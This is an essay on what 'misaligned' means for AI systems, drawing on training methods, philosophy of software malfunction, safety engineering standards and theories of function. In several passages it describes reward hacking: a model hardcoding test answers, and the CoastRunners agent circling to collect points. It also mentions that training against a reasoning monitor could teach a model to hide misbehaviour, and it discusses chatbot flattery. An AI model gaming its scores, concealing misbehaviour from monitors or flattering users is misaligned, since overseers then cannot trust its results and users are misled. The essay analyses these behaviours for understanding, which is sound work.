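# Can an AI system be misaligned without malfunctioning, and what should "misaligned" mean?

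## What "misaligned" says and how AI systems are trained

AI researchers call a system misaligned when its aims or behaviour do not match some target, such as a user's instruction, the developer's intention or a society's values. The word is much older than AI, and car wheels are a simple example of its use. A car's two front wheels can be undamaged and properly inflated but point in the wrong direction relative to each other. The tyres will then wear unevenly, and the car may pull to one side. Replacing the wheels would not help, so a mechanic fixes the problem by adjusting their angle.

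A wheel can be flat or cracked on its own, but it can only be out of line with something else. The right angle also depends on whose standard applies. Racing teams sometimes set their wheels outside the manufacturer's limits to make the car handle the way they want. Such a car is out of alignment by the manufacturer's specification but perfectly aligned by the team's. A mechanic could fairly object that something is wrong with the first car, namely the setting of its steering linkage, even if both wheels are sound. So that car shows that two things can be out of line when neither is broken, but not that there is no fault anywhere.

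Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, also treat AI alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what is being judged and what it should match. Their example is a recommender system, the software that picks the next post or video for a user. If the designers wanted clicks and the system gets clicks, it matches their wishes. Critics still call some of these systems misaligned because they compare them with values such as social cohesion or truthfulness. The two judgements don't contradict each other, because they compare the system with different things. The thing being judged also varies. It may be a model's answers on a test, a product in use, or a goal that the model is pursuing, and the rival definitions of "misaligned" differ largely in which of these they apply to.

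Of the many possible targets for alignment, Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes five from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can differ even in ordinary work. Someone who instructs a coding assistant to delete the old log files probably does not intend to lose the one file that an auditor will ask for next week.

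Großmann adds the condition that people must fix the target before they know how things turned out. Suppose that in 2000 an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, just as its users intended. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a standard based on consequences would make that system misaligned in retrospect, although nothing about the system had changed. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging an act on what was knowable at the time. The condition seems hard to reject for anyone who wants "misaligned" to be a testable claim.

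### How training produces a model

Whether a mismatch of this kind requires a fault depends a good deal on how developers make AI systems, which differs from how programmers make a spreadsheet. The core of a modern system is a neural network, a very long calculation. A language model's network turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has many billions of them, and everything it can do depends on their values.

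*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the first stage of training, called pretraining, finds those values. The weights begin as random numbers, so the first predictions are noise. The training program then feeds in a passage of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the program checks the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log₂ *p*. If the passage runs "the kettle is on the stove" and the network gave "stove" a probability of 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits. If it gave 1/2, the penalty would be 1 bit. Training tries to reduce the average penalty over the text, which is called the training objective or the loss.

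Gradient descent is the rule for changing the weights. For each weight, the program works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

If the slope for some weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. The program updates all the weights at once, takes another batch of text, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The network learns grammar and chemistry, without anyone entering them, to the extent that they help it predict text. Greene calls the expectation that such regularities will carry over to new text a hope. That description is apt because the objective measures fit to the training text, which doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere.

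A pretrained network continues text but is not yet an assistant. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The stage has grown in importance, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

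The scores can come from people. Usually, raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Direct preference optimisation instead learns from the comparisons without a separate reward, and Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate the feedback. Scores can also come from automatic checks, such as running a model's code against tests or comparing its final number with the known answer. These checks take little effort to run, and this affects which abilities improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes programming and mathematics as natural targets for reinforcement learning, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

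In each of these arrangements, the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. For example, a rater's approval stands in for helpfulness, and a passed test for working software.

Developers choose and clean the data, write the code that lays out the network and runs the training, and write the objective, including the tests and the instructions to raters. They do not write the weights, which are set by training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes the same contrast with older software: AI developers use a variety of methods, but mostly to harness the output of a simpler and less interpretable process, the training of a predictor on a very large body of data. So an engineer who finds that a model flatters its users will not find a line of code that tells it to. The engineer can look for ratings or examples that encouraged the flattery, change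 them and train again. But the training program may have no bug, since it may have adjusted the weights exactly as it should and the flattery may have raised the score.

### Scoring the result and scoring the steps

Much reinforcement learning is outcome-based, meaning that it scores the result of the model's work and ignores the steps that led to it. The alternative is to score each step. For example, if a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 4 pencils, the correct way to work out how many are left is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 4 = 32.

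Suppose a model is asked for 3 × 12 − 4 and writes 3 × 12 = 38, then 38 − 4 = 32. Both lines are wrong, but the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Outcome-based training checks only the 32 and gives full marks. In its simplest form, it raises the probability of everything in the attempt, including both wrong lines. Step-based training gives both lines zero. If the model instead writes 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 4 = 31, outcome-based training fails the whole attempt, including the correct multiplication, whereas step-based training credits the first line and marks down only the second.

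This example slightly overstates the problem with outcome-based training. Bad arithmetic seldom gives the right total, so luck of this sort mostly averages out over thousands of problems. But training will keep reinforcing a bad method that reliably earns the mark. A model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, and a check based only on results will reward that program every time. Researchers call this reward hacking.

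The outcome is an even weaker guide when tasks are long, because a single verdict leaves almost everything about how the model did the work unscored. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people around an hour and a half. A reasonable guess is that each attempt produced about a million tokens. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so training on tasks of this length would supply less than one bit per million tokens. In pretraining, every token brings its own correction. The Initiative acknowledges that the token count is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if it were far off.

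Scoring each step takes more work than scoring only the final answer, because a person or another system has to judge every step, and that judge can be wrong. Many tasks also have no agreed list of steps, and a model's written steps may not reflect the calculation that produced its answer. Großmann cites experiments in which monitoring a model's written reasoning helped to detect misbehaviour, but training against the monitor could encourage the model to conceal it. Step-based training brings the score closer to what the developers want, but the score on each step is still a proxy.

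### From Wiener's warning to "AI alignment"

The worry is older than these methods. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described machines that played checkers. The simplest ones gave fixed numerical weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. Better ones occasionally reviewed past games to work out which weighting best fitted the games won as opposed to the games lost, which is a simple form of outcome-based training. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this training, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it.

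Wiener's examples of what might go wrong involve no malfunction. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival, because the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener drew on cases like these when he wrote that we must make certain "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People who quote this line usually leave out that he was speaking of machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in. A badly chosen purpose is much less dangerous if the factory's owner checks on it every week.

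The line also assumes that somebody puts a purpose into the machine, which was roughly true of the bottle factory. Developers of a trained network instead supply data and an objective, and the network may learn an aim that fits the training data but differs from the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Half a century later Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, extended Wiener's warning into a criticism of the whole field. In a short essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, Russell observed that AI research had focused on maximising a given objective and left the choice of objective to others. A machine can maximise its objective very well and still make decisions that any ordinary person would find stupid. The standard defence is that the decisions were excellent and the objective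 was wrong, so the AI system is not at fault. Russell questioned this defence because we would blame a person who behaved that way. We expect people to learn what is desirable as well as what is likely to happen.

The comparison with a person does not settle this question. A machine that nobody built to learn what is desirable has not failed at anything it was built to do, and the fault could just as well lie in its design. Russell's own remedy is to change the design. The machine should start out very uncertain about what people value, learn it by watching them, and consult them before doing anything serious. In January 2020, Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* explained this programme to the public as a possible answer to "the AI alignment problem".

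That name was then only a few years old, and its origin is uncertain. A 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter discussed "value alignment" but had little effect. A history posted in the online discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the current term to a November 2014 essay in which Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". Rob Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, then picked it up, as did the researcher Paul Christiano by 2016. In another discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, someone from MIRI recalls that Russell suggested the word, but there is also a report from someone who asked Russell and was told he had not coined it. Both accounts rest on memory, so drafts of MIRI's research agenda are better evidence. The agenda still used "Friendly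 AI" on 23 October 2014 and had "aligned AI" by 20 November. Jha and colleagues date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, which is consistent with the drafts, since the adjective could easily have come first. The term became more widely used from 2018, when a newsletter and an online forum took the name.

MIRI dropped "value" from the phrase because its staff did not want people to think that alignment was only the problem of teaching a machine human values. The shorter term was more general, but it no longer specified what a system should be aligned with.

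Several questions about the word "misaligned" remain unsettled. One is whether a misaligned system must have something wrong with it. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they put loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability. Wiener's bottle factory would fit poorly in that category, since it did exactly what its program required. Another question is whether training for results produces misalignment unless developers take special care. A score never covers everything its designers want, which is some reason to suspect that it does, but the gap can be small or harmless. A third is whether the word explains anything. If a model deletes a customer's files and an engineer says it did so because it was misaligned, the engineer may have given a cause or may only have described the deletion again. Großmann warns that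 misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation once people infer it from bad results. A mechanic who blames a car's alignment can measure the angle of the wheels before and after the repair, but it is not obvious what the engineer would measure.

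## What counts as a malfunction in machines and software

Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner while doing exactly what its program required. Whether that was a malfunction depends on how broadly we use the word, because machines cause trouble in several different ways.

A machine can malfunction because a part is broken. If a car's starter motor has lost a few teeth, it will still start the engine on most mornings, but it will fail whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel it has to turn. Replacing the motor fixes the problem.

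A working part can also end up in unsuitable surroundings. Many fridge-freezers have a single thermostat, which measures the temperature of the fridge and switches on the compressor that cools both compartments. In an unheated garage in winter, the fridge stays cold on its own, so the thermostat rarely starts the compressor and the food in the freezer thaws. The thermostat still reads correctly, and the same appliance works well in a kitchen.

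Design errors are faults in the plan, so a thing built exactly to plan still does the wrong thing. One manufacturer sold a gas range without an adequate heat shield under the oven, and it tended to scorch the floor beneath even though nothing had broken or come loose. A petrol car is different because it pollutes while doing its job as well as anyone expects. Its engineers did not want the pollution, but they knew about it and built the car anyway.

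The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. If the manufacturer should have known that people keep freezers in garages, the thawed food looks like the result of a design error. Whether it is one depends on which surroundings a designer has to plan for, and testing the freezer cannot settle that.

Only some of these cases have a point of failure, meaning a part or step that departed from its own specification and whose correction would have removed the bad behaviour. The damaged starter motor meets both conditions. Heating the garage would have kept the food from thawing, but the garage was no colder than expected for an unheated one in January. A scratch on the motor's casing does depart from the specification, but repairing it would not make the car start. The oven is harder to classify. If the company's rules required a test for heat under the oven and somebody skipped it, the skipped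 test is a point of failure in the design process. If the engineers followed every rule but never thought about the floor, there is a design error but no point of failure.

A neural network can have a point of failure too, at least if its weights were written directly instead of learned. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks whose weights a language model wrote from plain-language specifications, without training data or gradient descent. One of them converts dates into days of the week. The language model had set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so every answer was off by a day. Once that constant was corrected, the researchers could prove that the network gives the right day for every date from 1600 to 2399. Outside those years it still returns a weekday and gives no warning, although no part of it is broken. The proof also shows only that the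 network matches its specification, so a network that correctly followed a mistaken calendar would pass.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

In *On malfunctioning software*, the philosophers Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish two kinds of malfunction. A dysfunction occurs when a thing fails to do what it is supposed to do, and a misfunction occurs when it can do its job but also has unintended and undesirable effects. For example, a film camera misfunctions if it takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the person holding it.

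Their definitions distinguish a type, such as a particular model of camera, from its tokens, which are the individual cameras. A token dysfunctions if it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect for its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if it hits as often as other guns of that type. If a company designs a ballpoint pen that writes poorly on most paper, the design deserves criticism, but no individual pen dysfunctions, because each works as well as that type can.

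A token misfunctions if using it produces a side effect that is a reason not to use it and that normal tokens of the type do not produce. A type can also misfunction, but it is compared with other possible types that have the same function. The gas range misfunctions as a type because other ovens cook without scorching the floor. Floridi and colleagues say that petrol cars do not misfunction as a type, even though burning fuel pollutes, because no comparable alternative was available without extraordinary effort. They expected this verdict to change once clean vehicles became widely available at similar cost.

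So a car could start to misfunction without changing at all. That is odd if a malfunction is a condition of the machine, but it makes sense if calling something a malfunction is partly a judgement about what the maker could have avoided. On this definition, a chatbot's flattery is a misfunction only if a chatbot could be otherwise as useful without it, and perhaps nobody knows yet whether one could.

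Floridi and colleagues treat the demand that a camera not burn anyone as a constraint on how it performs its function, not as part of the function itself. One could instead include the demand in the function, in which case an overheating camera would simply be dysfunctional and the distinction would be unnecessary. They reject this because the list of such demands would never end. The camera should also not smell, smoke or interfere with other appliances, and any description of its function would have to finish with "and so on". Their argument seems right for cameras, and developers of AI systems face the same endless list when they try to write down everything that a score should reward or penalise.

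### The argument that software cannot malfunction

Applied to software, these definitions give a surprising result. Floridi and colleagues conclude that software cannot dysfunction at all and can misfunction only in a limited sense. Their argument against dysfunction runs roughly as follows:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it performs worse than one can justifiably expect for its type.
2. All copies of a program carry out the same instructions, so on sound hardware no copy performs worse than the others.
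3. If one copy goes wrong because of a scratched disc or an overheated processor, the hardware has failed and the software has not. If a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) introduces an error, the fault belongs to the compiler, whose own copies also all behave alike.
4. If every copy does the wrong thing, the fault lies in the design that they share, and the designer is responsible for it.
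5. So neither a copy of a program nor the program as a type can dysfunction.

Floridi and colleagues treat misfunction similarly. In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file Windows needed to start. Several thousand computers would not start afterwards. Floridi and colleagues deny that the individual copies of the update misfunctioned, because every copy had the same flaw and there were no normal copies to compare them with.

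They do allow a loose sense in which a whole program can misfunction. Suppose a version of Microsoft Word restarted whenever a user typed some English, then switched to a right-to-left language and indented the text. If a comparable word processor handles the same keystrokes without trouble, that version of Word misfunctions by comparison. Even then, they trace the problem to an error in the design or specification.

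Software still goes wrong, but *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) argues that malfunction in the usual sense is only one of several kinds of computing error. The software blog Entropic Thoughts puts the same view more bluntly: "A design can contain errors, but it cannot fail."

The argument is weakest where it infers what a program is for from what it does. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. Floridi and colleagues say that, strictly, we should judge each copy as a program for adding, and that it never fails at adding. But if the code alone settles what a program is for, no program could ever fail to perform its function, whatever anybody wanted from it, which makes their conclusion trivial. A more modest reading is that the program fails to do what its designer wanted, and that the failure is the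 designer's. That is plausible, but it also applies to the badly designed pen. Software differs from physical artifacts in that its copies don't wear out or have manufacturing defects.

### Complete control

De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the whole case rests on two assumptions. The first, "complete control", is that an engineer determines a machine's behaviour entirely through the software. The second, "self-containedness", is that the software is a single closed unit. They find both assumptions throughout the literature on software engineering and think neither fits current practice.

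One argument against complete control is that modern programs are so complicated that no method of checking can be trusted to find all their faults. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Symons (2014) explains in *Software intensive science* how this growth in the number of paths limits the standard methods of error correction. Even the most complicated machines of the pre-digital age, by contrast, had few enough configurations that engineers could test each one (UnHerd, 2017).

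Software is not self-contained, because many people besides its author help make and run it. A program may depend on compilers, operating systems and shared libraries that its author did not write and that others keep changing. De Haas and Houkes conclude that a digital product's performance can change, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error.

The objection to self-containedness is more damaging than the objection to complete control. Floridi and colleagues could give up complete control and keep most of their argument, because a design error that nobody could have found is still a design error. They would only have to stop blaming the engineer. Giving up self-containedness would weaken their argument more, because it threatens the premise that all copies perform alike. Suppose two laptops have sound hardware and identical copies of a program, but one has a newer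 version of some shared library, and the program runs on one laptop and crashes on the other. One copy now performs worse than the other, and it isn't obvious whose design is at fault. Floridi and colleagues could compare only copies in identical surroundings, but that would exclude much of what users call malfunction.

The EVE Online bug can be blamed on different people. Floridi and colleagues blame the game's programmers, who chose a file name that was already in use. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, complain that de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the Windows engineers for not making the system refuse to delete the file. Either a different file name or a refusal by Windows would have prevented the damage. De Haas (2025), in a blog post about the paper, accepts that questions of what failed and why "generally do not have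 a single, clear answer".

### When nobody wrote the weights

This debate is about code that people write, whereas *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes neural networks as programs that emerge from data "without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation". Some of the argument against software malfunction still applies to them. A company may run thousands of copies of a language model, all with the same weights, and no copy wears out. Their answers vary because the system usually picks its words partly at random, but that isn't a defect in any one copy. If the model flatters its users, all the copies tend to do so.

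The claim that a fault common to all copies must lie in the design is hard to apply here, because nobody designed the calculation that produces the flattery. One can still call the combination of data, objective and training program a design, and Buda and colleagues do something close to this. They argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, since what it does emerges from running the training program on the data. They therefore consider the training data, the training program and the resulting model together. Primiero, who co-wrote both papers, now agrees that the assumptions of complete control and self-containedness no longer hold.

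Mistakes in the data or the training program count as design errors of the whole system. For example, a developer might forget to set how many examples the program processes at a time, so it uses an unsuitable default. That could be a point of failure in the ordinary sense, because the training didn't follow the developer's own plan, and someone can correct the mistake and train the system again.

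The trained model has other kinds of error. Buda and colleagues write the true answer as

Y = F(X) + ε

where X is the information that the model receives, F is the ideal rule for using it, and ε stands for everything else that affects the answer. Suppose that nine in ten patients with a certain set of test results have a disease. The best possible rule says "disease" for all of them and is wrong about one patient in ten. A trained model learns only an approximation of F, which adds further errors. So a wrong answer does not by itself show that anything malfunctioned, any more than one miss shows that the dart gun is defective.

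A model can also be right for the wrong reason. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to tell wolves from dogs using photographs in which the wolves often stood in snow, and the program learned to go by the background. Buda and colleagues call this an error of justification, even where the answers are correct. The error has a point of failure if the people who assembled the photographs had planned to vary the backgrounds, because the collection then departed from their plan, but not if they had planned only to include wolves and dogs.

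Angius and Plebe (2023), in *From Coding To Curing*, go further and argue that trained models cannot be evaluated as correct or incorrect, only for how well they hold up in experiments. This is too strong as a general rule. Nobody can write down mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives as the whole point of using deep learning for such tasks. But people can specify some of the properties they want, such as that imperceptible changes to a few pixels should not change the network's answer from "cat" to "dog". Researchers who repair networks work this way. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) treats a network that violates a required property as buggy.

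"Buggy" here describes the whole network. No individual weight has a specification to depart from, and repairers may be able to restore the property by changing any of several sets of weights. In the calendar network, by contrast, the specification showed that a particular 4 should have been a 5. A trained network can therefore malfunction, in the sense of failing a stated requirement, without having a point of failure inside it.

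De Haas and Houkes seem to have a stronger case than their opponents, since no developer has complete control over billions of weights. But denying complete control doesn't establish what the network should have done instead. For that we need an account of what a trained network is for, and philosophers disagree about whether designers, users or a history of selection determines this. In *Bias and Miscomputation*, Manganini (2025) would judge a machine-learning system by whether its different users' requirements converge, and not by its designer's intentions alone.

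A test by Buda and colleagues shows why it matters whose requirements define a malfunction. They asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for "A person holding a fork" and got realistic pictures of people with forks. When they asked for a person holding a knife, they got cartoon characters with wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" to the prompt produced realistic pictures with knives. The researchers suspect that automatic measures against violent or racially biased images caused the problem. The user did not get what they asked for, but if the suspicion is right, whoever added those measures may have got roughly what they wanted. It would then be misleading to say that the system malfunctioned without saying whose requirement it failed to meet.

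### Accidents in which nothing broke

Safety engineers have to prevent harm whether or not a philosopher would call it a malfunction, and they have long recognised that accidents can happen without any part failing. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes several such accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In one, a computer at a chemical plant controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of water to cool the reaction. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant developed a fault, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm.

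One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left its control settings unchanged. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low and the reactor overheated. The relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

Leveson points out that every component, including the software, worked as specified. The gearbox's low oil was arguably a fault, but it had nothing to do with the heat in the reactor, and any other alarm at that moment would have had the same effect. Topping up the oil would have removed the trigger and left the danger in place. The real problem was the rule about leaving the controls alone, which is sensible at most times but disastrous just after the catalyst has been added. This was a design error, and nothing failed at any particular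 point unless somebody skipped a review that the company required. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the same events would still have led to the release. Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties, and that engineers have to analyse how the parts of a system interact as well as whether each one works.

The car industry has a separate standard for each kind of hazard. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of a vehicle's safety-related electrical and electronic systems. It defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure, or an unintended behaviour, with respect to the design intent. This definition is much broader than any that Floridi and colleagues would accept. If a programming error makes the brake controller in every car of one model release the brakes, that counts as a systematic fault under the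 standard, even though every copy of the software is identical.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that fall outside that standard. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because the intended function, or its implementation, is insufficient. The specification may omit a situation that occurs on real roads, or the technology may not be good enough to handle it. For example, an emergency braking system might fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun, although the camera is undamaged and the software runs exactly as written. Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too heavily on an assistance system,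 and its introduction specifically names machine learning as an area where these insufficiencies matter.

Whether a flattering chatbot is malfunctioning depends on its design intent. If the intent was an honest assistant, flattery is unintended behaviour and fits the broad meaning of malfunction in ISO 26262. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control among malfunctions, which would require a meaning about as broad. If the intent was only what the training objective rewarded, the chatbot does what it was built to do, and the problem is an insufficient specification of the kind that ISO 21448 addresses. Engineers can usually look up the intent for a braking system in a long list of written requirements. AI developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but the score used in training may capture only part of the behaviour described.

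## What a trained network is for

A flattering chatbot may do exactly what its training rewarded but not what its developer publicly promised it would do. Whether it is malfunctioning depends on whether its function is to do what training rewarded or what the developer promised. Philosophers have argued for decades about what gives a thing a function, mostly using hearts, noses and tools as examples. Three of their answers lead to different verdicts on the same trained network.

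### Three accounts of function

A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only the first is its function. The selected-effects account, developed by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander among others, explains this by the nose's history. Noses exist because they helped our ancestors breathe, not because they held up glasses. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) gives three reasons to accept this account. It distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, it explains why the trait exists, and it allows for malfunction. A broken arm still has its function, even though it can't perform it, because the function depends on what arms did in the past.

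The traditional account of function applies only to things that reproduce or get copied. Garson drops that condition and requires only that a thing lasted longer than its rivals because of something it did. If a patch covers one of a kitten's eyes from birth, the connections that carry signals from the open eye displace the others in the visual part of the brain. Covering both eyes has no such effect, so disuse alone can't explain the result. Connections between brain cells have no offspring, but the surviving ones lasted because they carried visual information, and Garson concludes that carrying it is their function. Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, but hardness is not their function, because the rocks aren't rivals and one rock's survival makes no difference to another's.

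Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account in the 1970s. On this view, the function of a part is whatever it contributes to some ability of the larger system, regardless of the part's history. The heart's function is to pump if we are explaining how blood circulates, but to make a noise if we are explaining how a doctor diagnoses a faulty valve by listening. The account has trouble with malfunction, since a heart that has stopped contributes nothing to circulation and so would have no function there to fail at. Its defenders usually reply that the heart is malfunctioning relative to what hearts normally contribute.

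Most people would say that a tool is for whatever its designer intended. A flying machine that never left the ground was still for flying, because its inventor built it for that, even though it had never flown and couldn't. Garson offers his theory for biology and does not mind if it doesn't fit tools. Trained networks are a hard case because they have something in common with both tools and living things. People make them on purpose, as they make tools, but a process more like learning shapes their internal structure.

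### Whether training counts as selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that the selected-effects account also applies to language models. Weight settings that reduce prediction error tend to persist during training, much as traits that help an animal survive tend to persist in nature. So a setting's function depends on how it helps reduce prediction error. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights specifically to reduce this error, but they don't think the difference matters. That seems right, because on this account something's function depends on why it persisted, not on how it first appeared.

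Garson's requirement of competition is harder to meet. Gradient descent normally adjusts one set of weights rather than choosing among competing sets. Garson also denies that brain connections gain new functions when use strengthens them without competition. On a strict reading, then, the individual weights of a network might have no functions.

The difficulty is smaller for behaviour, at least in reinforcement learning. The probabilities of the possible actions must add up to 1, so when training makes a high-scoring action more likely, it makes the others less likely overall. A rat learns in a similar way, by trial and error, to pull a lever instead of jumping because the lever brings food, and Garson counts that as selection.

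Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in treating learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right, with no need for a population of rivals. The system must have features that can persist or change, and it must act on an environment whose feedback determines which features persist. A feature's function is then to do whatever caused it to persist. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly allows functions to come from learning and design as well as from evolution.

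Butlin also distinguishes having a function from having a goal. A heart has a function, but it does not pursue anything. He thinks the same is true of AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to label photographs from correctly labeled examples. Its answer to one photograph did not affect which photograph came next, so it could not learn to choose answers for their later effects. Systems trained by reinforcement learning can learn to choose actions for this reason. In a game, an action may earn nothing now but make a large reward possible three moves later, and the usual training methods credit that action with part of the reward. Butlin concludes that such a system, taken as a whole, has the goal of getting more reward over an episode. He denies that language models trained only to predict text have goals in this sense.

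### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent (a system that chooses its own actions) that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting green blocks along the route, not by making progress around it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

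The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and keep knocking over the same three blocks, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored about 20% higher on average than human players. This is an example of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, because the agent scored well in a way its designers did not intend.

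On the selected-effects account, one can argue that nothing malfunctioned. A disposition has the function of producing whatever effect caused training to preserve it. Training preserved the disposition to circle because circling raised the score, so the disposition's function is to raise the score, and it did so on every lap of the lagoon. A malfunction would be something like turning too late and missing the blocks. Catching fire would count only if it lowered the score. On Butlin's account of goals, the agent as a whole did not malfunction either, since its goal was more reward and it got more.

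If the designers' intention determines what the network is for, the agent failed, because they wanted a boat that finished races. The causal-role account can't be applied until someone chooses an ability to explain. The parts of the network that time the turns have a function in explaining its ability to score, but they contribute nothing to finishing a race. Researchers can use this account to describe how the network works, but not to determine whether the boat should have been in the lagoon.

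The first two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Millikan distinguishes direct functions from derived ones, which a new thing inherits from the mechanism that produced it. Butlin points out that forms of learning themselves have functions, because they came from either evolution or design. Perhaps developers keep using reinforcement learning because it tends to produce systems that do what the developers want. If so, the boat might inherit the function of racing, and its circling would be a failure on the selected-effects account too.

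The boat probably does not inherit anything so specific. Developers use reinforcement learning for thousands of purposes, and in all of them it reliably raises whatever score they supply. There was no long line of earlier training runs that survived because they produced boats that finished.

The argument works better for commercial chatbots. A developer typically trains several versions of a model, tests them and releases one, so the versions compete to be released. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that such design choices amount to selection, at least to the extent that they do for other artefacts. If a company discards a version because it flatters people, it selects against flattery even though the training score favoured it. If it releases that version because users keep coming back, flattery has been useful in both training and release, and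 is hard to call a malfunction on this account.

The designers' intention is not entirely clear either. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting blocks as a reward that changed the best strategy from racing to going in circles. OpenAI's researchers chose to train on those points, so the agent did what they specified but not what they hoped for. We normally judge success by what the designers hoped for. If a tailor writes down the wrong measurement and cuts the cloth exactly to it, the suit is still a failure, because it was meant to fit the customer. The boat's failure was likewise a design error, with no broken part.

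An odder consequence of the selected-effects account is that one of two identical networks can be malfunctioning while the other works properly. OpenAI suggested training the agent to imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. Suppose that such an imitator somehow ended up with exactly the same weights as the circling agent. The imitator would be malfunctioning, because its training favoured racing like a person, while the circling agent would be working properly. Nobody could tell them apart by examining their weights or watching them play. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises a related worry about a creature with no history of selection, which would have no functions, however much it resembled an ordinary animal. Butlin accepts that history matters in this way. This dependence on history is less of a practical problem for AI than for animals, since developers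 can keep records of how they trained a network.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the boat race, it was fairly clear what training had selected, because the agent could score without finishing while it was learning. When two effects coincide throughout training, as they often do, it is less clear which one was selected. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this objection to selected-effects theories using the example of a frog that snaps at flies. If every small, dark, flying thing in the frog's surroundings was a fly, then evolution favoured catching flies and catching small, dark, flying things equally. A frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made a mistake if its function is to catch flies, but not if its function is to catch small, dark things. Neander took roughly the second view of toads.

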